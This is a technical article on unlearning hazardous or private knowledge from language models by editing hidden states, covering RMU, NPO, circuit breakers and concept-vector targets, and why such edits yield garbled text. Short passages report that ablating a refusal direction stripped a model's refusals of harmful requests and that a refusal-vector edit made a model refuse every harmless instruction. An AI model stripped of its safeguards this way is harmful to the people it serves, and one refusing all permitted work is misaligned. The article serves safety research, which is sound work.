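# Unlearning by editing a language model's hidden states, and when it breaks the model's text

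## Unlearning by editing hidden states, and what counts as broken output

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on some of its data. For a large language model, that data may be a person's private details, a copyrighted book, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. One family of methods fine-tunes the model so that its internal activations change on text about the unwanted subject but not on other text. These methods can lower test scores on the subject almost to the level of guessing. They also tend to make the model write nonsense when the subject comes up, and sometimes when a harmless question only touches on it.

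The motives for unlearning are partly legal. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites models that repeat social security numbers or passages of the Harry Potter novels, as well as European and Californian privacy laws that let people demand deletion of their data. It also mentions the worry that a model could help with biological weapons. In principle the clean remedy is to train a new model from scratch without the unwanted data, but at the scale of current models that usually costs too much. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) adds that, for hazardous knowledge, developers often don't know which training texts gave a model a capability, so they have no exact list of what to leave out.

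Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, think this difference is large enough to need separate terms. They would reserve "unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified dataset, judged by comparison with a retrained model, and they class work on hazardous knowledge as suppressing a capability. The wider usage has stuck, but they fairly warn that a low score on hazardous questions does not show that the training data's influence is gone.

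### From tokens to hidden states to the next word

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how a transformer, the standard design, processes them. The model first looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which copies information from the vectors of other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Neither layer replaces the vector. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result back in:

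h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the token's vector after block ℓ, h(0) is the embedding, and a(ℓ) and m(ℓ) are the vectors that the block's attention layer and MLP add. The running sum is called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation, which has from a few hundred numbers in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one.

After the last block, a matrix called the unembedding converts the hidden state into one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model picks the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again. Anything an early layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so an unlearning edit in an early layer affects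 every later layer. Each token the model writes also becomes input for the next, so a bad token can make later ones worse.

### Training on the output or on the hidden states

Nearly all the methods need a forget set, which is text about the subject to be removed, and a retain set, which is text on which the model should behave as before. In TOFU, a test built on 200 invented authors, the forget set is exactly the biographies that the model must forget. No such exact set exists for hazardous biology, so *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used relevant research papers as a sample of the subject and Wikipedia text as the retain set. The training objective usually combines a forget loss, which falls as the model's behaviour on the forget set moves away from the original, with a retain loss, which rises as its behaviour on the retain set drifts. A weight sets the balance between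 them.

Output-level methods apply the forget loss to the model's output probabilities. The simplest is gradient ascent, which lowers the log-probability of the forget set, whereas ordinary training raises the log-probability of the training text. Log-probability has no lower bound, so gradient ascent can keep lowering it indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues analyze a small classifier in which the gradient stays the same size even for an example the model has already forgotten, so each further step changes the weights as much as the last. In their experiments, the model's general usefulness soon fell to zero and its answers became gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

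Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares the probability p of a forget-set answer under the edited model with its probability q under the original. The loss for each example is (2/β) log(1 + (p/q)^β), where β is a positive constant. As p approaches zero, the loss levels off at zero, and the gradient fades for examples already forgotten. Letting β approach zero recovers gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent, and on TOFU it produced more sensible text. However, *TULIP* (2026) compares answers from several edited models and finds that NPO sometimes changes only the form of an answer and leaves the fact in it. It suggests this happens because NPO suppresses the tokens of the original answer, so a reply that opens with a different token can still state the same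 fact.

Representation-level methods apply the forget loss to hidden states partway up the model's stack of layers. The best known is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), introduced by Li and colleagues, which pushes hidden states on forget text towards a fixed random vector. Its retain loss penalises any distance between the edited model's hidden states on retain text and those of a frozen copy of the original. RMU runs quickly. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) timed a run on a seven-billion-parameter model at 103 seconds on one graphics processor, about half the time that gradient ascent took. But the objective has no term for the words that the model should write about the removed subject, so its text on that subject is a by-product of how the upper layers process the altered hidden states. Much of the broken text arises for this reason.

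### Three benchmarks and three aims

Most of the evidence comes from the same few tests. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover material close to dangerous knowledge but leave out sensitive details, so the score is an indirect measure of hazardous knowledge. Guessing gives 25%, and the goal of unlearning is to bring the score down to about that level. MMLU uses the same four-choice format to test general knowledge in 57 subjects, and unlearning should leave this score about the same. MT-Bench is a set of multi-turn conversations in which another language model grades the replies from 1 to 10.

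The table gives results from Li and colleagues, who removed biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge from three models. They did not remove chemistry knowledge because they doubted the benefit would outweigh the harm to the models' general ability. LLMU is an output-level method that builds on gradient ascent.

| Model | Version | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
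| Zephyr-7B | original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B | LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B | RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | original | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 8.30 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 8.17 |

These numbers, on which RMU looks close to ideal, don't measure the text that the edited model writes about biology. To score a WMDP or MMLU question, the software takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest logit as the answer, so the model never has to write a sentence. MT-Bench does require sentences, but in general conversation. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) asked edited models to answer WMDP questions in free text and measured how improbable the answers were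 under a second, unedited model. For Zephyr-7B, this measure rose from 6.0 to 24.8 after RMU, while the MT-Bench score fell only from 7.3 to 7.2.

They therefore judge a method by its resistance to attack and by three other aims. The edited model should lack the knowledge (innocence), keep its other abilities (specificity), and write fluently even when a prompt concerns the removed subject (seamlessness). Nobody disputes the first two aims, but seamlessness is more contested because the right behaviour on the removed subject depends on why someone removed it. A model that never saw the data would write ordinary sentences and get the facts wrong, so an edited model meant to imitate it should do the same. *TULIP* points out that even a polite refusal departs from this standard. *BLADE* (2026), whose method sometimes produces non-linguistic tokens, defends them on the grounds that a plausible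 wrong answer about private or hazardous matters may mislead the reader, whereas obvious noise will not, and that a filter can turn the noise into "I don't know". This argument has some merit for hazardous knowledge, provided that the noise appears only in response to prompts about that knowledge.

### Four kinds of output

Suppose someone removes a model's knowledge of baking and then asks it what makes bread dough rise. The answer can go wrong in at least four ways.

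| Kind of output | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Repetition or blank lines | "The dough dough dough dough dough dough" |
| Word salad | "Oven whereas of seventeen kneadly, the lamp upward were" |
| Fluent but irrelevant | "The ferry to the island leaves at nine, and dogs travel free." |
| Fluent but wrong | "Dough rises because the salt in it swells as it warms." |

Repetition, blank lines and word salad are degenerate text, meaning output that is no longer usable language. The term excludes the two fluent kinds of output, even if they are unhelpful.

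All four occur in practice. Gandikota and colleagues developed ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which trains a model to write like a novice in the subject. When they removed the part of the training that protects fluency, the model answered a question about viruses with blank lines. When they replaced two of the training targets with random ones, it answered by repeating a single meaningless word with a rising count. Given a prompt optimised by an automated attack, a model trained with RMU produced word salad: "represents from were mak bls coming". The full version of ELM produces text that is mostly fluent but often irrelevant. One reply to a virology question drifted into video games, and another became a page of quotations with doubtful attributions. Fluent wrong answers are typical of methods that steer a model away from a particular fact. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated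 Activation Redirection* (2026) reports plausible but incorrect statements about TOFU's invented authors, and suggests that the steering disturbs the memorised detail while leaving the rest of the sentence's context intact.

The same method can also produce different kinds of output on different prompts. In *TULIP*'s comparison, RMU's output contained the supposedly forgotten fact on some questions and degenerated on others.

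Distinguishing the kinds of broken output matters because a given test may detect only some of them. Ling and colleagues counted output as degenerate if it was empty, extremely short or highly repetitive. On harmless questions placed after a hazardous one, gradient ascent always produced degenerate output by this definition, while RMU never did. Yet RMU's answers were much worse than the original model's, with word overlap with the correct answer falling from 27.9% to 18.1%. Scores for forgetting can instead miss gibberish. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) notes that its own forgetting score rewards a model for not reproducing the answer, which gibberish also achieves. None of the edited models in that work refused any of 400 questions on the forget set, and when they failed, their output was degenerate.

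### Three places where damage shows

A model edited to unlearn baking might produce broken text when someone asks about dough. Some users would accept this damage because it falls on the removed subject. The model might also break on a harmless prompt that touches the subject, such as a sum about a baker who sells twelve loaves at three pounds each. If it breaks when asked for the capital of Peru, the damage has spread to all prompts.

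Damage to knowledge near the unlearned subject is the easiest to overlook because averages over a broad test hide it. Li and colleagues found that RMU preserved MMLU scores in college biology and college computer science but sharply lowered them in virology and computer security, where the questions are introductory and legitimate. Unlearning can also disrupt the response to a harmless prompt from an unrelated field if the prompt contains a word that is common in the forget set. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) models this effect as a random shift in the hidden states that is sometimes large enough to change the answer.

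Ling and colleagues asked edited models which pigment makes plants green. After RMU, the model correctly answered chlorophyll. But when they put a note before the question, stating that the prompt appeared in a biosecurity review and that no operational instructions were needed, the model replied "This is a saaaa". With the same note, a question about which blood cells carry oxygen produced a muddled sentence about people involved in accidents in 2019.

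Their larger tests showed the same pattern. RMU left Zephyr-7B with 56.5% on ordinary MMLU questions, close to the original 58.1%. When a WMDP question and its answer preceded each MMLU question, the original model still scored 55.9%, but the RMU model fell to 29.5%, barely above chance. A milder test replaced one answer option with a forget word, such as the name of a virus in a question about scar tissue. The original model scored 61.1%, a little better than on the unaltered questions, presumably because the odd option is easy to rule out. The RMU model scored 52.6%. Ling and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the RMU figures are averages over ten runs, and the gap between the models after a WMDP question is far larger than the variation between runs.

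Damage that affects all prompts is easy to notice. After gradient ascent, the same Zephyr model answered even the plain chlorophyll question with stray punctuation, and its MMLU score dropped to 27.0%. Representation-level methods can also cause such damage. When Gandikota and colleagues applied RMU to Mistral-7B, MMLU fell from 59.7% to 27.1% and MT-Bench from 3.2 to 1.0, the lowest possible score. They tried only a modest range of settings for RMU, which was not their own method, so a more careful search might have done better. Even so, RMU severely damaged Mistral-7B, while it lowered MMLU by only about a point on Zephyr-7B, a model of the same size.

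## What the hidden states are pushed towards

RMU barely harmed Zephyr-7B but wrecked Mistral-7B, so its success depends on its setup. The most basic choice is the target, the point towards which training pushes the hidden states on forget text. RMU's target is a random vector. Later methods use noise, any vector at a right angle to the original hidden state, or a direction that represents a concept such as refusal. Much of this work bears on the unsettled question of whether a target works because of its length or its direction.

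### RMU's random vector

Before training, RMU draws one number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the hidden state. Dividing the resulting vector by its own length gives a vector u of length 1, which stays the same throughout training. The target is c·u, where the steering coefficient c sets the length. Write h(t) for the hidden state of token t in the model under training, and g(t) for the same token's hidden state in a frozen copy of the original. Li and colleagues define the two losses as

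F = average over forget tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

R = average over retain tokens of ‖h(t) − g(t)‖²

and train on the total F + αR. The double bars with the superscript 2 mean squared distance (the sum of the squared differences between entries), and α is the weight of the retain loss. The whole procedure is short:

```
draw u with entries between 0 and 1, then divide u by its length
repeat for each pair of a forget text and a retain text:
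    F = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the forget text
    R = average of ‖h(t) − g(t)‖² over the retain text
    change the weights a little to reduce F + α·R
```

To remove two subjects, Li and colleagues alternate between them, with one update on biology and the next on cybersecurity.

Suppose that hidden states had only four entries and that the draw gave u = (0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7). With c = 10, the target is (1, 5, 5, 7). In a forget text about baking, the token "dough" has the hidden state (2, −1, 0, 1). Subtracting it from the target gives (−1, 6, 5, 6), so its forget loss is 1 + 36 + 25 + 36 = 98. A gradient step of size 0.1, applied directly to the hidden state, would close a fifth of the gap in each entry. The new hidden state would be (1.8, 0.2, 1.0, 2.2), with a loss of 62.7. Its length would grow from 2.4 to 3.0, compared with the target's length of 10.

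Real training changes the model's weights instead, so the same step also moves the hidden states of other tokens. If it moved a retain token by a squared distance of only 0.02, the total loss would rise by 24 at α = 1,200, the weight on the retain loss that Li and colleagues chose for Zephyr-7B.

Every forget token has the same target. Training pushes the hidden states for "yeast" and "oven" towards (1, 5, 5, 7), as it does for "dough". If they all reached it exactly, the layers above could not distinguish the tokens. The right value of c varies widely because the normal length of a hidden state differs between models and layers. Li and colleagues used 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for both Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B.

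The direction of u is much less random than its name suggests, because all its entries are positive. Compare it with the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1), using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at a right angle. A number drawn evenly from 0 to 1 has an average of 1/2 and an average square of 1/3. With d entries, the dot product of the draw and the all-ones vector is therefore about d/2, while their lengths are about √(d/3) and √d. The cosine is

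(d/2) / (√(d/3) · √d) = √3/2 ≈ 0.87,

an angle of 30 degrees. If all directions were equally likely, a typical cosine in Zephyr-7B's 4,096 dimensions would be about 0.016 in size. Two separate draws of u also resemble each other, with a cosine of about 0.75. Repeating RMU with several random seeds therefore tests only a narrow cone of directions, and stable results across seeds reveal little about the others.

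### Is it the length or the direction?

RMU's predecessor, CUT, pushed hidden states on hazardous text towards a direction intended to represent a novice in the subject. After further tests, Li and colleagues concluded that CUT worked by making the hidden states longer, and that the novice direction contributed nothing. They replaced that direction with a random vector of the same length, and the method worked as well as before. When they tracked RMU on Yi-34B, the hidden states on forget text lengthened sharply after about 200 updates, while those on harmless biology and computing text kept roughly their original length. They suggest that later layers have trouble processing such long vectors.

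In 2024 the results were a clear advance. As the earlier table shows, RMU brought the biology scores of three models close to guessing, at a cost of two points or less on MMLU. None of three older methods came close on Zephyr-7B. LLMU hardly lowered the biology score, and the other two removed less knowledge than RMU and did more damage:

- SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original on forget text and agree with it on retain text, reached 43.8% on biology, but MT-Bench collapsed to 1.43.
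- SSD, which shrinks the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, reached 50.2% on biology, with MMLU at 40.7%.

The baselines were weak, since SCRUB and SSD were methods for image classifiers. Nobody had tried to lower the chemistry score, and RMU left it at 45.8%. But RMU greatly lowered scores on the most closely related MMLU subjects, with virology falling from 52.4% to 25.9% and computer security from 65.0% to 45.0%.

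Later experiments show that the target's length is not all that matters, because its direction must also stay consistent. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Zephyr-7B towards its original hidden state plus a long random vector. When they kept the same random vector throughout, the average WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. When they drew a new one at every step, it fell only to 53.1%, and the hidden states on WMDP text stayed almost parallel to the originals, with a cosine of 0.98. Training minimizes the squared distance to the target, so if the target keeps changing, the best hidden state is the average of all the targets. Random vectors spread evenly around zero average out to zero, which leaves the original hidden state.

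### Turning away from the original hidden state

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, dropped the fixed target. They wanted to stop a chat model from completing a harmful answer even after someone has tricked it out of refusing, so they changed its hidden states on harmful answers rather than on documents about a subject. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that look risky. For Llama-3, which already refused many requests, they added examples of refusals.

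Their method, Representation Rerouting, compares the hidden state h of a harmful text with its original value g:

forget loss = ReLU(cos(h, g))

At the start of training, h equals the original hidden state g, so their cosine is 1. The loss reaches zero when h is at a right angle to g. Turning h further doesn't lower the loss, because the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If g is (2, −1, 0, 1), then (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5, 0) both give a loss of zero. Training can move h to whichever zero-loss state is easiest to reach, and nobody has to choose a target length for h.

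The weights of the two losses change linearly during training. At step t of T, the forget loss has weight α(1 − t/2T) and the retain loss has weight αt/2T. For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues used α = 10 and 150 steps, so the weights start at 10 and 0 and finish at 5 and 5. Early training mainly disrupts the harmful states, and later training gives more weight to preserving the others. The method trains low-rank adapters, which are small updates added to the weight matrices, and a run takes 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

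The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests, first without any attack and then on average across ten conditions, nine of which were attacks. The comparison model had adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attacks generated during training.

| Model | Version | MT-Bench | Knowledge and reasoning (%) | Complied, no attack (%) | Complied, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
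| Mistral-7B-Instruct | original | 7.60 | 65.4 | 57.8 | 76.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | adversarial training | 6.00 | 61.2 | 16.5 | 31.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Representation Rerouting | 7.53 | 65.4 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | original | 8.05 | 68.8 | 12.4 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Representation Rerouting | 8.00 | 68.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 |

Degenerate text is part of this method's design. Under attack, the edited model commonly begins a harmful answer and then switches to meaningless output before it reveals anything useful. To measure side effects, Zou and colleagues gave the models 500 ordinary requests and counted both stock refusal phrases and output with suspicious perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is) as refusals. The refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3. These increases are modest for a safety filter, but a user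 with a harmless question may receive nonsense instead of a polite refusal.

Zou and colleagues call the random vector "neither necessary nor optimal", partly because its length needs so much tuning. Their evidence depends on the model. Training with RMU's loss, which uses the random vector, failed to converge on Llama-3. On Mistral it converged and reduced harmful compliance to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for Representation Rerouting, but it scored lower on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability (7.1 against 7.5).

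They also tried drawing a new random vector at every step on Llama-3. Training failed when the vectors were centred on zero but succeeded when all their entries were positive, with harmful compliance at 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for Representation Rerouting. The calculation about the all-ones vector probably explains the difference. Positive vectors share a common direction, so training towards a new one at each step still pushes the hidden states steadily in that direction.

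Representation Rerouting doesn't settle whether length matters, however. Its loss doesn't depend on length, yet Zou and colleagues saw the hidden states grow dramatically in many cases once the method took effect. A right angle may be enough by itself, or the growth may also contribute.

### Noise as a target

*Representation Noising* (2024) was instead designed to protect against someone who has a model's weights and fine-tunes it on harmful examples. A model that only behaves safely on the surface soon goes back to its old behaviour under such fine-tuning, so the method tries to leave less harmful information in the hidden states for the fine-tuning to build on. Its training objective has three parts, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). One weakens the model's ability to predict harmful text, another preserves performance on harmless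 tasks, and the third pushes hidden states on harmful text towards random noise.

RMU pushes the hidden states of all forget tokens towards one point, whereas Representation Noising tries to make them match a distribution of random vectors. If it succeeded fully, a hidden state would carry no information about the harmful text that produced it. The method applies this pressure at layers throughout the model to keep the information from surviving elsewhere.

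### Weighting the entries of the hidden state

RMU pushes every entry of the hidden state towards its target, whether or not that entry has much to do with the subject. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, weight the entries instead. Their method, SRMU, first averages each entry over the forget set and over the retain set. The version that worked best gives each entry the weight

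log(1 + forget average / retain average)

and then divides all the weights by the largest. The formula needs positive averages, so an implementation presumably takes absolute values first. SRMU also picks a random sign, +1 or −1, for each entry. The target is the product of sign, weight and a coefficient c.

If the four forget averages are 4, 1, 1 and 2, and the retain averages are 1, 1, 4 and 2, the weights are 1, 0.43, 0.14 and 0.43. With the signs +, −, −, + and c = 10, the target is (10, −4.3, −1.4, 4.3). The entry most specific to the forget set gets the largest push. The third entry, which is more active on retain text, gets a target close to zero, but the forget loss still changes it by pulling it towards that small value.

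Chen and colleagues tested the parts of this design on Zephyr-7B. "Weighted" in the table means that the target used the weights just described.

| Target | MMLU (%) | WMDP average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 58.5 | 54.8 |
| zero | 58.4 | 53.9 |
| random signs, weighted (full SRMU) | 57.1 | 27.2 |
| random entries between 0 and 1, weighted | 56.7 | 27.6 |
| random signs, unweighted | 51.7 | 25.0 |
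| all +1, weighted | 28.8 | 24.3 |
| all −1, weighted | 24.8 | 25.6 |

Setting the target to zero had almost no effect, so pulling the unimportant entries towards zero is probably harmless at this layer. MMLU drops by more than five points without the weights, but random signs beat RMU's kind of draw by less than half a point on either test.

The last two rows are strong evidence that the target's direction affects what the model keeps. At the same c, a target with all signs positive is exactly as long as one with random signs, but it reduced MMLU almost to the level of guessing. Oddly, a target with entries drawn between 0 and 1 did little damage, even though it points only about 30 degrees away from the all-ones vector before weighting. Length may explain the difference, since at the same c the all-ones vector is about 1.7 times as long, and more if the draws are rescaled to length 1 as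 in RMU.

In the standard set-up, with Wikipedia as the retain set, SRMU does only slightly better than RMU, scoring 57.1% against 56.9% on MMLU and 27.2% against 28.4% on WMDP. Differences of that size could come from chance or tuning. The gap widens when the retain set comes from the same field as the forget set and shares much of its vocabulary. In that case, RMU averaged 44.8% on WMDP and scored 51.9% on MMLU, while SRMU scored 37.7% and 52.5%. Adaptive RMU, which adjusts c during training, did little better than RMU, at 43.5% and 51.2%. SRMU's result is the best of the three, but its WMDP score is still well above guessing, and the edit lowers MMLU by six points. None of these scores measures whether the weighting makes the edited model's text more readable.

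### Directions that stand for a concept

If a target's direction affects what a model keeps, it might also add something to the model. Dang and colleagues tested this with directions that have a known meaning. To find a direction for truthfulness, for example, they recorded the model's hidden states on true and untrue answers, then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, form the concept vector v.

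They tried two targets, where g is again the original hidden state and g·v measures how far it extends along the concept direction:

- Representational Addition uses g + c·v.
- Representational Ablation uses g − c(g·v)v.

Take g = (2, −1, 0, 1) as before and let v = (0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7), so g·v = 0.4. With c = 10, addition gives the target (3, 4, 5, 8), which still includes the original hidden state that RMU would discard. Ablation with c = 1 removes the concept exactly, reducing the extent along v from 0.4 to zero. Dang and colleagues used much larger values, such as c = 50 for truthfulness on Zephyr-7B. At that setting the extent along v becomes −49 times its original value, or −19.6 in the example. The name "ablation" is misleading here because the target lies far on the opposite side.

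The training removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge, with Wikipedia as the retain set. The table lists the side effects of addition on prompts unrelated to either subject.

| Model and concept | Side effect measured | Original (%) | Random vector (%) | Concept vector (%) | MMLU with concept vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, truthfulness | score on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness | 55.0 | 55.9 | 62.3 | 54.9 |
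| Zephyr-7B, positive sentiment | negative film reviews labelled positive | 13.3 | 16.8 | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, Vietnamese | continuations of English text that contain Vietnamese | 0 | 0 | 62 | 51.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, refusal | harmless instructions refused | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 62.5 |

Forgetting still worked reasonably well. Zephyr-7B's average WMDP score fell from 54.4% to between 25% and 29% in these runs, and Llama-3's fell from 58.7% to 31.8%. In the last row, Llama-3 refused every harmless instruction in the test but still scored 62.5% on MMLU, against 63.8% originally, so a developer who looked only at WMDP and MMLU would have approved it.

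Editing hidden states can also remove a safeguard. Ablation along the refusal direction reduced Llama-3's refusals of harmful instructions from 98.1% to 1.9%. Adding a concept vector while the model runs, without training, changed truthfulness too, but it didn't produce selective forgetting, because scores on WMDP and MMLU either both stayed the same or both fell.

These side effects appear on film reviews and everyday instructions, which are in neither training set, although the forget loss acts only on biology and cybersecurity text. Addition also matters because it keeps the original hidden state. When Dang and colleagues used the truthfulness vector in RMU's own loss, Zephyr-7B scored 56.1% on the truthfulness test, barely above the 55.1% it scored when RMU used a random vector.

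Random vectors are not always neutral either. Dang and colleagues prove that a random direction is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to any given concept vector. In 4,096 dimensions, the chance that their cosine is above 0.1 in absolute value is at most about three in a billion. But the proof assumes that all directions are equally likely, which isn't true when RMU draws each entry from 0 to 1. A concept vector that leaned towards the all-ones vector would overlap with RMU's target in every run.

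Even without such an overlap, a random target can do damage. In one of their runs with a random vector, Mistral-7B failed to answer either "positive" or "negative" for 93.2% of positive film reviews. In another run, with negative reviews, the figure was 0.5%. The MMLU scores were 51.3% in the first run and 55.9% in the second, a gap too small to suggest such a large difference in behaviour.

A meaningful target could help avoid gibberish, and Dang and colleagues describe two attempts to use one. Shen and colleagues redirect the hidden states of forget text towards those a model has when asked about an invented person or place, which it cannot answer questions about but can still write about coherently. ReVa, a variant of RMU, uses a refusal vector as its target. The second approach is risky because a push towards refusal can spread to every request, as the Llama-3 result shows.

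### Different targets for knowledge and toxicity

The best target may also depend on what someone wants to remove. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) compares unlearning hazardous knowledge with unlearning toxic language on four models of seven or eight billion parameters. For knowledge, the paper keeps RMU's random vector but replaces squared distance with a cosine loss, 1 − cos(h, c·u). The coefficient c no longer has any effect, because changing a vector's length doesn't change its direction. The paper also uses a cosine in the retain loss and adjusts α automatically during training.

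Each model's score was how much it had forgotten multiplied by how much of its MMLU score remained, after correcting for guessing. A higher score is better, and a model whose MMLU score has fallen to chance gets zero.

| Model | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Cosine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
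| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The cosine version ranked first on three models and destroyed the fourth. Its successes suggest that a method can work without pushing hidden states towards a particular length, but Atil and colleagues changed three things at once, so the new forget loss may not be the only cause. RMU made almost no difference on three of the four models, so its 2024 results evidently don't carry over to a new model without careful tuning.

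For toxicity, the same cosine objective reduced toxic output by only 2–3%. Atil and colleagues then trained a classifier at each of nine layers to find that layer's toxicity direction, and penalised the square of the hidden state's component along it. This loss falls to zero once the hidden state is at a right angle to the toxicity direction, so it doesn't push the state towards a particular target. Toxicity fell by 6–24%, depending on the model.

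They attribute the difference to how models represent the two things. On Llama-3.1-8B, the toxicity directions of most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, so no single direction could work for the whole model. But the number of layers may matter as much as the target. In their tests on that model, applying the toxicity loss at only one or two layers left toxicity close to its original level, and they did not try the random vector at nine layers.

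## How altered hidden states become broken text

In Zephyr-7B, RMU's forget loss usually acts on the output of layer 7. More than twenty later layers, whose weights are unchanged, then process that output to predict the next word. These layers still perform the computations they learned in pre-training, but on forget text their inputs no longer resemble anything from that training. Part of the damage comes from a routine step that rescales hidden states.

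### A long vector drowns out the original signal

Before an attention layer or MLP reads the residual stream, the model normalises each hidden state to a standard size, but the residual stream itself keeps its original size. A common version divides each entry by the root mean square of all the entries (the square root of their average square), then applies a learned scale to each. The model normalises once more just before the unembedding.

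Each layer therefore depends on the relative sizes of a hidden state's entries, not on its length. If training adds a much longer vector to the hidden state, the original values make up only a small share of the sum, and normalisation shrinks them.

In this example, "dough" again has the hidden state (2, −1, 0, 1), "oven" has (−1, 2, 1, 0), and the edit adds the same multiple of u = (0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7) to both. The table leaves out the learned scale.

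| Length of added vector | "dough" after normalisation | "oven" after normalisation | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.63, −0.82, 0.00, 0.82) | (−0.82, 1.63, 0.82, 0.00) | 3.65 |
| 10 | (0.56, 0.75, 0.94, 1.50) | (0.00, 1.21, 1.04, 1.21) | 0.79 |
| 40 | (0.30, 0.94, 0.99, 1.43) | (0.14, 1.06, 1.01, 1.35) | 0.21 |
| 400 | (0.21, 0.99, 1.00, 1.40) | (0.19, 1.01, 1.00, 1.40) | 0.02 |

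The two hidden states in the residual stream differ by (3, −3, −1, 1) in every row, so the information that separates them is still there. But when the added vector is long, the next layer receives almost the same input for both words.

The effect of adding a vector depends on its length relative to ordinary hidden states. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) changes the tense of a model's sentences by adding vectors to its hidden states. Changing the tense took multipliers of 5 to 25 on Llama-8B but 100 to 250 on Qwen-7B, whose hidden states are generally longer. The paper suggests, as one explanation, that overwriting a longer hidden state takes a longer added vector.

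Reducing RMU's loss can also pull the forget states together, which adding a common vector cannot do. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, split the loss into two parts. The first is the squared distance from the average forget state to the target, and reducing it moves the whole group. The second is the average squared distance of the individual states from their own average, and reducing it collapses the group to a point. For "dough" and "oven" with the target (1, 5, 5, 7), the loss is 88, with 83 from the first part and 5 from the second. Training could remove 94% of the loss here by adding the same vector to both words' states, without bringing them any closer together.

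Shkabrii and colleagues illustrate complete collapse, in which every token has the same hidden state, with a model that should forget the jobs of an invented author's parents. The father was a florist and the mother a game developer. After the collapse, questions about the father and the mother produce the same hidden states, so both must get the same answer or none. Their own method, PINT, only trains the final hidden states on forget text to carry no information about the next token, so these states can still differ from one another. The edited model can then give the parents different wrong jobs, such as actor and literature professor.

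### When the prompt stops mattering

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) studies activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. The paper proves that as the vector added at every position grows without limit, the logits approach values that depend only on the vector's direction. Each later layer reads a normalised input, so the amount it adds to the residual stream stays bounded however large the steering vector becomes. At the final normalisation, a large enough vector therefore makes everything else negligible, including whatever came from the prompt.

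Their experiments on eleven models are consistent with the proof. As the steering strength increased, most tokens became more probable and then less probable, until a few dominated. Prediction error on a million tokens of web text rose and then levelled off, as expected once the output no longer depends on the input. The dominant tokens were usually related to the steered concept, such as "happiness" for joy. But sometimes the most probable token was a hyphen or a full stop, and the output degenerated.

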